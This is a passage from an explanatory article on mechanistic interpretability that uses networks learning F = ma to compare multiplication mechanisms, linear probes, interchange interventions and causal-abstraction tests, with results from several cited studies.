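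In the staggered design, each hidden unit depends only on m + a or only on m − a, so on a plot of mass against acceleration, its activation would change only along one diagonal. A linear probe could closely read m² + a², which is a function of m + a plus a function of m − a, but not m² − a², which is the product of m + a and m − a. A trained network may also use sums such as 0.7m + 0.2a, as long as the unwanted squares cancel in the output. It then need not show either the diagonal activations or this difference in what the probe can read.

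### Logarithms

For positive numbers, a network can also multiply by adding logarithms. To multiply 3 by 2, it would add ln 3 (1.099) and ln 2 (0.693) to get 1.792, then take the exponential to get 6. A ReLU network with two hidden layers could approximate the logarithms in the first layer and the exponential in the second.

A given error in the sum of the logarithms changes the force by a fixed percentage. If the sum is too large by 0.01, the force is about 1% too large, whether it is 6 or 600. With evenly spaced thresholds on m + a and m − a, the largest error is the same size for small and large forces. The pattern of errors could therefore give a first hint about the mechanism, although a trained network's approximations may be too uneven to show a clear pattern.

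The obvious quantity to look for in the activations is ln m, but a linear probe may not distinguish it from m. For masses spread evenly between 1 and 5, a unit that holds ln m predicts m with an R² of 0.96. The masses need to cover a much wider range for this test to be informative.

Zero has no logarithm, and neither do negative numbers, at least among the real numbers. This is a problem for F = ma because accelerations can have either sign. One remedy is to take the logarithm of the absolute value plus a small constant, but then 3 × (−2) comes out as about 6. *KAN 2.0* (2024) gives another remedy, which adds a constant c to both inputs and corrects for it afterwards:

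ma = exp(ln(m + c) + ln(a + c)) − c(m + a) − c².

With c = 5, m = 3 and a = −2, this is 24 − 5 − 25 = −6. It works only if every input is greater than −c.

### Layers that multiply by design

Some networks have multiplication built in. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. One such unit is enough to compute F = ma, with m as one sum and a as the other. The result is exact for all inputs, apart from any error in the weights. The unit's activation contains only the force, so a researcher looking for the mass has to examine the two sums before the multiplication.

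Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed a way to analyse these layers from their weights alone. They use a table of numbers, the interaction matrix, to describe how a chosen output depends on each pair of inputs. They then split this matrix into eigenvectors, which are directions in the input space that contribute separately to the output. Each contribution is a constant times the square of a weighted sum of the inputs.

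For force equals mass times acceleration, the interaction matrix has 0 for mass with mass and for acceleration with acceleration, and 1/2 for each of the two mixed entries. Its eigenvectors point along m + a and m − a, and their contributions are

(m + a)²/4 and −(m − a)²/4.

The quarter-square formula writes the product ma as the sum of two terms, (m + a)²/4 and −(m − a)²/4. For 3 and 2, these are 6.25 and −0.25. The interpretability method describes a unit that directly multiplies m by a with this formula. The description is correct, but a researcher should not take it as evidence that the layer computes the two squares as separate steps.

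Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, though not multiplication. A network had to decide whether an image of a handwritten digit resembled a particular "1" or its negative. The method consistently found one dominant eigenvector, which was enough on its own to do the task. They had to train a bilinear model because the method doesn't work on the ReLU-type network from the original challenge.

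The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, or NALU, uses logarithms. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, gave it one part that adds or subtracts and another that computes

exp(W ln(|x| + ε)),

where x is the list of inputs, ε is a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, and the weights W tend towards −1, 0 or 1. A learned gate chooses between the two parts. Trask and colleagues tested it on the product of two sums taken from a list of 100 numbers. Its error rounded to zero both inside and outside the training range.

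Madsen and Johansen ran the same kind of task 100 times per model and counted how often each came close to a perfect solution. The NALU never succeeded, but its multiplying part succeeded in 31% of runs when used without the gate. On a smaller task with four inputs, the NALU succeeded in 26% of runs. Madsen and Johansen also found that the gate settled on addition or multiplication almost at random. Trask and colleagues' tables give one error per model rather than a success rate over many runs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

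Their replacement, the Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU), avoids logarithms. It multiplies one factor per input, and each factor is

w × input + 1 − w,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the input, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. With both weights at 1, inputs of 3 and 2 give 6. With both at 1/2, a typical value at the start of training, they give 2 × 1.5 = 3. Negative inputs and zero cause no difficulty. The NMU succeeded in 98% of runs on the large task and 94% on the small one.

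None of the models could learn from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, where the product is almost indistinguishable from a linear formula.

The weights of a unit that multiplies by design can still be misleading. When Madsen and Johansen trained the NMU together with a second network that read handwritten digits and passed it the values, the two sometimes learned an unintended solution. For example, the reading network could output 81 for a 9, and the NMU could use a weight of 0.1 to turn this back into 9 (0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9). A researcher who looked only at the weight would think that the unit mostly ignored that digit. Madsen and Johansen added a training penalty to prevent such solutions.

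### Outside the training range

The mechanisms can produce nearly the same outputs on the training data and very different outputs elsewhere. The table compares idealised versions built for masses and accelerations between 1 and 5. The softplus units use inputs divided by 10, and the ReLU units have thresholds 1/4 apart.

| Mechanism | 30 × 20 | 3 × (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Two squaring units | 600 | −6 |
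| Four softplus units | 339 | −5.94 |
| Staggered ReLU units | 207 | −6 |
| Logarithms of absolute values | 600 | 6 |
| One bilinear unit or NMU | 600 | −6 |

The ReLU units get 30 × 20 wrong because they have no thresholds beyond the training range, so both chains continue in straight lines. Their answer for 3 × (−2) happens to be correct because both approximate squares are too small by 1.25, and the errors cancel.

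Trained ReLU networks behave in much the same way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that their predictions become linear almost immediately outside the training data, along any straight line from the origin. It proves this for networks with one hidden layer. Rocha and colleagues caution that the theorem does not automatically cover smooth activation functions. The GELU network they measured, for example, diverged on both sides, although one might expect it to flatten out on one.

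On Trask and colleagues' product task, an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden units had a mean squared error of 6.1 inside the training range and 183 outside it. The increase looks smaller on their main measure, from 2.6% to 5.0%, because that measure divides by the error of an untrained network, which also grows when the numbers get larger. Even when trained only to return a number between −5 and 5 unchanged, their networks with nonlinear units failed on numbers far outside that range.

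Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the rule that produced the data. The table largely fits this view, but a small error in the weights need not cause a large percentage error in the result. Suppose the squaring network has an output weight of 0.26 instead of 0.25 for (m + a)². It then gives 6.25 for 3 × 2 and 625 for 30 × 20, both about 4% too high. A test outside the training range can therefore rule out a mechanism made of a few linear pieces, but it cannot distinguish two squaring units from one multiplying unit.

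### What trained networks seem to do

Nobody seems to have published a full account of how an ordinary ReLU network trained to multiply two continuous inputs computes the product. The clearest evidence comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which apply an adjustable curve on every connection and add the results at every unit. These curves are easier to recognise than the weights of a ReLU network.

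*KAN* (2024) trained such a network on x × y and removed the unimportant units, leaving two in the hidden layer. The curves matched the formula 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). A network trained to divide positive numbers kept one hidden unit and subtracted logarithms. *KAN 2.0* also trained a network on x × y but reports the quarter-square formula, and calls the match "far from obvious" from the diagram. Different runs can evidently learn different formulas for the same product. When *KAN 2.0* added units that can multiply, the network used only one, and all its curves were straight lines. Multiplying units are simpler and easier to interpret, which is also why *SINDy-KANs* (2026) adds them.

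The evidence for ReLU networks is indirect. The sum and difference units in the 2018 particle physics study are consistent with the quarter-square formula, but that network only had to find the sign of the product, which |x + y| − |x − y| gives without any squaring.

For products of two numbers between 0 and 1, adding one crease along the line m = a to the best linear formula raises its R² from 0.857 to 0.96. Adding another along m + a = 1 raises it to 0.994 and gives the four-unit ReLU formula, centred on the middle of the range and rescaled. Of nishio's 40 runs on this task, eight ended with an R² between 0.957 and 0.960, and six between 0.992 and 0.994. Many of the networks may therefore have stopped at one or two creases, but this is only a guess, because creases in other places could give similar values and nishio did not report the weights. The best run with 16 units reached 0.998,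 whereas 15 units with evenly spaced thresholds could exceed 0.999.

Even for modular addition, which researchers have studied much more closely, the ReLU layer remained unexplained for some time. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that earlier work described the overall algorithm but not how this layer worked, and that one study replaced ReLU with squaring units to simplify the problem. It explains the layer as performing numerical integration, approximating an integral by a sum over its units, which no one would have guessed from the formulas above.

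An informal experiment with cubic polynomials shows how hard it is to confirm a mechanism that looks familiar. The experimenter trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to calculate the value of a cubic from x and two coefficients, including a, the coefficient of x². He analysed the last hidden layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, in this case 64, and allows only a few, here four, to be active at a time.

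He first compared the features with the roots and turning points of the polynomials but found no clear pattern. An AI coding assistant then searched the activations for patterns and found nine features that depended on x and a only through a single sum, x + ca. The median c was 0.3. In the 16th century, Cardano published a method for solving cubic equations that begins with a very similar sum, x + a/3, which removes the x² term.

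The features' resemblance to Cardano's substitution might be a coincidence. Every ReLU network begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, and an open-ended search through 64 features is likely to find something that looks familiar. The tasks also differ, since Cardano's method finds the roots of a cubic and the network only had to calculate the cubic's value. The experimenter then strengthened and weakened the features, which should have moved the curve sideways if they encoded Cardano's substitution. The curve stretched vertically instead, and he left open whether this counted against his interpretation.

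## What the known law settles and what it leaves open

Researchers who know that a network has learned F = ma can predict how its output will respond to any change in mass or acceleration. They can't infer from the law whether the network computes the product by squaring sums, adding logarithms or some other method.

### Checks that follow from the law

Let f(m, a) be the network's output. The table lists six checks that follow from f(m, a) = m × a, for a mass of 2 and an acceleration of 3. The last two columns give the results for the linear formula 2m + 2a − 4 and for twice the smaller input, which the four-unit ReLU formula computes for positive numbers.

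| Check | m × a | 2m + 2a − 4 | Twice the smaller input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, f(2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Slope with respect to mass (should equal a) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope with respect to acceleration (should equal m) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed second derivative (should be 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs exchanged, f(3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Mass doubled and acceleration halved, f(4, 1.5) | 6 | 7 | 3 |

At this point the linear formula gives the right force, the right slope for acceleration and the right result after the exchange. A researcher who made only these three checks would miss the error.

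The mixed second derivative is the amount by which the slope for acceleration rises when the mass rises by one unit. Software that differentiates a ReLU network will report it as 0, even if the network multiplies well, because the output consists of flat pieces. The researcher can compare four outputs instead:

[f(m + h, a + k) − f(m + h, a) − f(m, a + k) + f(m, a)] / (hk) = 1.

With steps of 1 from the point (2, 3), this is 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1. The steps h and k must not be too small, because if each output is off by at most ε, the result can be off by as much as 4ε/(hk). For the ReLU design with thresholds 1/4 apart, ε is 1/256, so steps of 1 give an error of at most 1/64. With steps of 1/8, all four points can fall on the same flat piece, which makes the result 0.

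Slopes also need a wider tolerance than outputs. In the same ReLU design, the slopes can be off by up to 1/8, although the force is never off by more than 1/256.

Most of the checks are weak on their own because wrong formulas can pass them. The formula ma + 5m has the right mixed second derivative everywhere, m + a passes the exchange test, and (ma)² doesn't change when the mass doubles and the acceleration halves. Some combinations of checks are much stronger. If multiplying the mass and dividing the acceleration by the same positive number never changes the output f(m, a), then f(m, a) = f(ma, 1) for positive accelerations. Also confirming that f(m, 1) = m for every mass is then enough to establish the whole law for those accelerations.

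The range of the data limits these tests. With inputs between 1 and 5, the pair (2, 3) can become (4, 1.5) but not (6, 1). The exchange test works only for values that both inputs can take, so it can't be used on negative accelerations if all masses are positive.

### One function, many circuits

Some differences between networks don't matter for an explanation. Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for differences that do matter, where two explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

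In one study, researchers trained small networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Writing 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 turns XOR into multiplication, so the task is F = ma with inputs limited to +1 and −1. The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively.

The first search started from circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

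The second search started from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both formulas fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In another XOR network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas that their method could build from AND, OR and NOT within a fixed depth, and only four fitted. All 56 compute XOR, so the interventions ruled out 52 formulas that no test of the output could have.

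When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only the sparser circuits in these experiments. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity.

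These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. In one circuit, for example, one interpretation labels a neuron as the OR of its two inputs, and another labels it as a copy of the first. The first input is NAND, which is 1 unless both original inputs are 1, and the second input is NOR, which is 1 only if both are 0. Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is also 1, so the two labels always agree in normal use.

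XOR also has only four possible input pairs, so an incorrect label can easily match all of them by chance. Mass and acceleration are continuous, so a wrong formula can fail on many more inputs. But no formula will match a trained network exactly, so the number of acceptable explanations depends on how much error the researcher tolerates.

Retraining can also change the circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on the running parity of binary sequences, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd. This is equivalent to tracking the sign of a running product of +1s and −1s. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that passed more than 90% of interchange interventions had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

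Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always settle such cases. In a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a signal can reach the output through either of two components, A and B. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B work equally well and are the same size. Interventions on the individual components settle the question by showing that the circuit contains both. If researchers can't make those interventions, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway is sufficient.

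The problem doesn't seem limited to tiny networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition was an early example of a task that networks can solve with two different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the known Fourier-based strategy the Clock and show that very similar networks often use another, which they call the Pizza.

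Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two inputs. To do this it has to multiply their coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, which it can do using absolute values. The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

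Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms partly by the scores a network gives each possible answer. In the Pizza, but not in the Clock, the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. They analysed one network without adjustable attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different inputs. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

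When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. They suggest that attention makes multiplication easier, while ordinary ReLU layers are better suited to computing absolute values. They also found networks that used neither algorithm.

The output of an F = ma network reveals less about its algorithm than the output of a modular addition network. A modular addition network with 59 possible answers produces 59 scores, and the task only requires the correct answer to score highest, so the pattern of the other scores can reveal the algorithm. An F = ma network produces one number, which the law determines completely, so any evidence about the algorithm has to come from inside the network, apart from small errors and behaviour outside the training range.

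### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes it as a translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on the activations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables. Researchers call the function that locates the variables in the activations an alignment map.

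A linear map can make two algorithms indistinguishable. Suppose a layer holds the mass and the acceleration, and the rest of the network multiplies them directly. A researcher wrongly believes that the network uses the quarter-square formula, with m + a and m − a as its variables. The researcher takes a run with inputs 2 and 3, keeps its difference, −1, and replaces its sum with 12, the sum from a run with inputs 5 and 7. The quarter-square formula predicts (144 − 1)/4 = 35.75. The network gives the same output, because the layer now holds 5.5 and 6.5, whose product is 35.75.

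Given a sum of 12 and a difference of −1, the network will output exactly 35.75, the product of the corresponding mass (5.5) and acceleration (6.5). The test succeeds because the sum and difference contain the same information as the two inputs. To find out whether the network uses squares, the researcher has to intervene later, where the squares should appear.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, however complex, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output. The map can then recover the original inputs from the activations, compute whatever variable the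 algorithm needs, and produce activations that lead to the required answer.

For example, a researcher might claim that a quarter-square network adds logarithms. A complex enough map could identify the mass and acceleration from the activations and calculate ln m. After the researcher replaces ln m, the map could return activations that give the new force. The network would pass the test even though it never calculates a logarithm.

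The proof's remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task. F = ma doesn't always meet the proof's conditions. Real-valued inputs are not countable, although the numbers a computer can store are. Different inputs also don't always produce different activations, since two squaring units respond identically to (3, 2) and (−3, −2). The proof concerns networks that choose among separate answers, so a researcher would first have to round the force.

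The problem also appears in experiments. One task was to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the most complex maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to untrained networks in over 80% of interventions. Another task was to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. Complex maps matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models, even though those models couldn't do the task.

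The obvious reply is to restrict how complex the map can be. In the language-model task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They also stress generalisation, because their complex maps failed when the test sentences contained new names. With F = ma, a researcher can easily fit the map on some pairs of mass and acceleration and test it on others.

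*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even linear maps can create false effects. Its thought experiment gives a language model an extra neuron that records grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Changing the gender through the map then changes the verb, even though the model never uses the extra neuron. The paper also reports using linear maps to find such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

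The same can happen with F = ma. Suppose the network also receives the object's colour as a number c and stores it in a hidden unit that doesn't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer carries the force F. A researcher uses a linear map to describe the layer with the coordinates c and F − 10c, then replaces c with c′ and keeps the second coordinate fixed. This changes the force by 10(c′ − c), as if the network used the colour.

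The researcher would recognise this result as false because the law doesn't include colour. Doing the same with an unused copy of the mass would usually fail as well, because each unit of mass would add the same force whatever the acceleration. But if the network holds ln F just before taking an exponential, and an unused unit holds ln m, a map with the coordinates ln m and ln F − ln m gives the right force every time. The researcher can't detect this mistake from the law, because the force does depend on the mass.

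Checking the intermediate steps as well as the output makes the test stricter. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that the usual score for interchange interventions doesn't directly compare a network's internal values with the algorithm's. They require each proposed step to match what the network computes at that point, and the output to stay the same when the proposed step replaces the network's own. Both requirements must also hold when all the steps up to each point are combined, because small errors can add up.

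To test whether a network uses the quarter-square formula, F = ((m + a)² − (m − a)²)/4, a researcher would check for the sum and difference, then their squares, and finally the force. A network could also compute ln m without using it, and a similar check would still find it. The researcher would therefore also have to show that removing each quantity in the proposed calculation changes the output.

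### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can learn more about a network's algorithm if they choose the weights themselves. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its first two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. The next two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The network then determines whether the two comparisons gave the same answer. If the inputs are all +1 or −1, this is equivalent to finding the sign of the product of all four.

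A planted algorithm can still have more than one description. Geiger and colleagues show that a one-to-one relabelling turns an algorithm that calculates the answer directly from all four inputs into the algorithm with two separate comparisons. A researcher has to decide which relabellings to allow before using the network as ground truth.

Tracr, a compiler for transformers, automates this approach by turning a short program into a network's weights. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow chosen circuits, so their weights look more natural than compiled ones.

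For F = ma, a researcher could set a network's weights by hand to follow the ReLU design with evenly spaced thresholds. They would know which units approximate (m + a)² and which approximate (m − a)², and could check whether a circuit-finding method separates the two groups. Success would not guarantee that the method works on trained weights, but if it failed, the researcher would know what it had missed.

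An interpretability method may be correct even if it finds a different circuit from the one planted in the network. Planting an algorithm guarantees that the network contains at least one correct explanation, but other circuits may reproduce the same output. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to implement a logic gate.

### Which claims the law can judge

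If a network follows F = ma closely over some range, researchers can use the law to rule out false claims about how its output depends on its inputs there. For example, they can rule out that acceleration has no effect, that mass and acceleration have separate effects that add up, or that the object's colour matters. They can also rule out a proposed algorithm that computes the wrong function, such as twice the smaller input. But they first have to check that the network follows the law. A network that has only learned 2m + 2a − 4 does add separate effects, so a method that reports this is correct even though the report contradicts the law.

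The known law can support the claim that certain activations encode the mass and that the network uses them, because researchers can calculate the force that an interchange intervention should produce. The evidence is stronger if the map between activations and mass is simple and also works for new pairs of inputs, and if removing the activations damages the output. The evidence is still indirect, because intervening on the unused copy of ln m can also give the right force.

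Researchers cannot determine from F = ma alone whether a network multiplies by squaring sums or by adding logarithms, because both methods produce the same force. They also cannot determine which of two overlapping circuits is the real one, or whether a layer represents mass and acceleration or their sum and difference. To decide between such explanations, they need predictions from the proposed algorithms, such as what a particular hidden unit should contain or how the output should change when they alter that unit.

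## Testing probes: readable quantities and quantities the network uses

Researchers have to look at the activations to choose between explanations that all fit the law. They usually fit linear probes first, then use interventions to test whether the network uses the quantities the probes decode.

### Fitting a probe at each layer

The researcher freezes the weights, runs the network on new pairs of mass and acceleration, and records the 32 activations of each hidden layer. The researcher then fits a separate probe by least squares for each combination of layer and quantity q. The quantity can be m, a, F, or an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, such as (m + a)².

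The researcher then calculates R² on rows that were not used to fit the probe. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the rows into five parts, fits the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

Fitting a probe to a shuffled target shows why probes need to be tested on new rows. The researcher assigns the masses to the rows at random, which removes any real relationship between the activations and the masses. With n rows and p activations, the probe still has an average R² of p/(n − 1) on the rows used for fitting, or 0.32 for 100 rows and 32 activations. On new rows, its average R² is below zero, which is worse than always guessing the mean. A clearly positive value on new rows would suggest a leak between the fitting and test rows.

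Another baseline leaves out the network and predicts q from the raw inputs, m and a. For mass, this gives an R² of 1, so a high R² for mass in a hidden layer shows only that the layer hasn't lost it. For force, the baseline R² is 6/7 when both inputs range from 0 to 1, and 0 when both range from −1 to 1. Even with the second range, a high R² for force in a hidden layer doesn't by itself show that training produced it.

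An untrained network with the same layers is a much harder baseline to beat. Random ReLU units already bend their inputs, and a probe can combine the bends. Suppose the network has random weights and no added constants, and both inputs vary evenly from −1 to 1. The best formula that a probe can then build for the force, however many units or layers the network has, is

0.4(|m + a| − |m − a|),

a rescaled version of the four-unit ReLU formula. Its R² is 24/25, or 0.96, and 32 random units should come close to it. A researcher could therefore read the force almost perfectly from a network that nobody has trained.

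*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares probes on trained and untrained copies of a network that assembles molecules. Probes on the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score for every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. A single untrained copy may not be enough, because random weights vary. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for models of brain recordings, two random draws differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

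Training on the wrong law can also make a quantity easier to read. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained one network on simulated fluid flow and another on the same starting fields with made-up, non-physical dynamics. Probes read three flow quantities, including enstrophy (a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls), better from the second network. For F = ma, the equivalent comparison would be a network trained on the sum-based control data.

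A researcher can test a trained probe on inputs where the usual correlations no longer hold. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls success on such altered inputs strong decodability. If every row in the training data has a force of 6, a probe for mass can calculate 6/a. For a mass of 2 and an acceleration of 5, that probe would output 1.2 instead of 2.

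### Turning 6 into 15

Suppose an interchange test has a base run with mass 2 and acceleration 3 (output 6) and a source run with mass 5 and acceleration 4 (output 20). When the researcher copies the activations thought to represent mass from the source run into the base run, the new output depends on what those activations encode.

| Copied activations | New output |
|---|---|
| The mass, which the network uses | 5 × 3 = 15 |
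| The acceleration, which the network uses | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Both inputs, or the finished force | 20 |
| Something that doesn't affect the output | 6 |
| The mass, in a network that computes 2m + 2a − 4 | 12 |

Copying a whole layer gives 20 in any accurate network, so the test is informative only when the researcher copies part of the layer.

Even with a perfect probe, it is easy to copy the wrong values from the source run into the base run. Suppose a layer has activations h₁ = m + a and h₂ = a, and (h₁, h₂) is (5, 3) in the base run and (9, 4) in the source run. The probe h₁ − h₂ gives the mass exactly.

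In a common form of the test, which Liao and Cao use, the researcher moves the base activations along the probe's weights until the probe reads the source's value. The weights here are 1 and −1, so h₁ rises by 1.5 and h₂ falls by 1.5, which gives (6.5, 1.5). The probe now reads 5, but the acceleration has dropped to 1.5 and the output is 7.5. The test fails even though the network uses the mass, because the weights that read the mass don't match how the activations change when only the mass changes.

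The remedy is an alignment map that also covers the acceleration. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the general procedure, in which the researcher converts the activations into coordinates for the variables, replaces one coordinate, and converts back. With the coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂, the base run has values (2, 3). Replacing the 2 with 5 and converting back gives activations of (8, 3) and an output of 15.

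The researcher repeats this for many pairs of runs and compares each output with the source's mass times the base's acceleration. Liao and Cao instead score the correlation between the change in output and the change in the quantity. That score would fail for F = ma when accelerations are spread evenly around zero. A higher mass then raises the force when the acceleration is positive and lowers it when the acceleration is negative, so the correlation is 0 even if the network uses the mass perfectly.

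Their two controls still apply here. They repeated the interchange with a random direction and with the direction from a probe fitted to shuffled values, and required a score near zero for both.

In one of Liao and Cao's systems, a particle orbits a centre, and its angular momentum is a difference of two products of position and velocity. A probe read the angular momentum with an R² of 0.99, but changing it along the probe's direction had almost no systematic effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of 0.02). The correlation rose to 1.00 for an extra output that they trained to depend on the angular momentum. The network could predict the next state directly from position and velocity, so it did not need the angular momentum. An F = ma network, by contrast, has to output the product itself.

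Liao and Cao also warn that their test can underestimate how much a network uses a quantity. If a layer holds several copies of the mass and the test changes only one, the others may still determine the output.

### A network that represents steps it doesn't pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied both probes and interventions to a task whose formula suggests clear intermediate steps. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to return the digit of N at that position in base B. In base 10, for example, position 0 of 347 holds a 7 and position 2 holds a 3. The formula is

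digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. For position 2 of 347, the network might compute 10² = 100, then 347/100 = 3.47, and then 3.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starts, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On new combinations of number and base, one network scored 99.5% and the other two made no mistakes, for an average of 99.83%.

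The probes seemed to confirm the step-by-step algorithm. A transformer has a separate set of activations for each character of its input. At the character for D, a probe for Bᴰ reached an R² of 1.00 after the first layer, and a probe for the quotient N/Bᴰ reached 0.96 two layers later. At the output, a probe for the final digit reached 0.94 in the last layer.

Linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for Bᴰ, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the digit. The untrained networks did much better, and for some quantities nearly matched the trained ones. Darade and Thorat therefore calculated how far training closed the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score of 1. Raising R² from 0.96 to 0.99, for example, closes three quarters of the gap. In their networks, training closed 98% of the gap for Bᴰ and 89% for the digit, but never more than about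 33% for the quotient at the D character.

The perfect score for Bᴰ may partly reflect how few values there were to predict. Each network's probe data had ten bases and fewer than 60 combinations of base and digit position, while the probe took 384 activations as input. The folds were random, so the same combinations could appear in both the fitting and test data. The probe could then predict the right value for each combination even if the network had never computed a power. Fitting the probe on some bases and testing it on the others would check this.

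In their causal tests, Darade and Thorat focused on attention from the output positions to the D character. Blocking this attention in all ten layers reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it in only the last eight layers left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it in the last nine reduced accuracy to 35%. The network evidently depended on information it read early, which doesn't match the probe results, in which the quotient was most readable in the third layer.

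They then replaced what the output positions read from the D character with the corresponding information from a donor run. Suppose the network is finding the digit at position 0 of 347 in base 10, which is 7. If the D character passes on the quotient, then a donor run with the number 258 should change the answer to 8. If it passes on only the digit position, this donor should have no effect, but a donor run with D = 2 should change the answer to 3.

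The results clearly favoured the second account. Donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer, while donors that differed only in D produced the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. When Darade and Thorat replaced the information in just the second layer, the donor's answer appeared 68% of the time on average across the three networks, ranging from 43% to 81%.

A backward search from the output found three sparse circuits of attention routes that could do most of the task. The circuits kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and answered 93.4% of the test questions correctly. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any circuit, 17 appeared in all three. Information about N, B and D travelled along mostly separate routes and came together only at the output.

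The networks therefore made the quotient readable at the D character without sending it from there to the output. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the networks never compute the quotient. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the networks could compute it there. The evidence is also limited to one task, one route to the output and three networks of the same design, although a five-layer network showed the same pattern.

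An F = ma network with ordinary layers has no separate positions or attention routes to block. A researcher has to find the representation of mass among 32 activations, all of which may mix mass with other quantities, so the choice of direction matters more.

### Why a probe can favour directions that do nothing

Emneby and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a probe. Ordinary least squares minimises only the prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.

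Suppose a layer encodes the mass in two activations, x and y. The network uses x, which is a slightly distorted copy of the mass. The other activation, y, is exactly one thousandth of the mass and has no effect on the output. Ordinary least squares puts a weight of 1,000 on y and none on x, because this predicts the mass perfectly. The interchange test then changes y from 0.002 to 0.005, and the output stays at 6. Under ridge regression, a weight of 1,000 on y adds a penalty of 1,000,000λ, while a weight of about 1 on x adds only about λ. With a large enough λ, the probe uses x instead and predicts the mass slightly less accurately.

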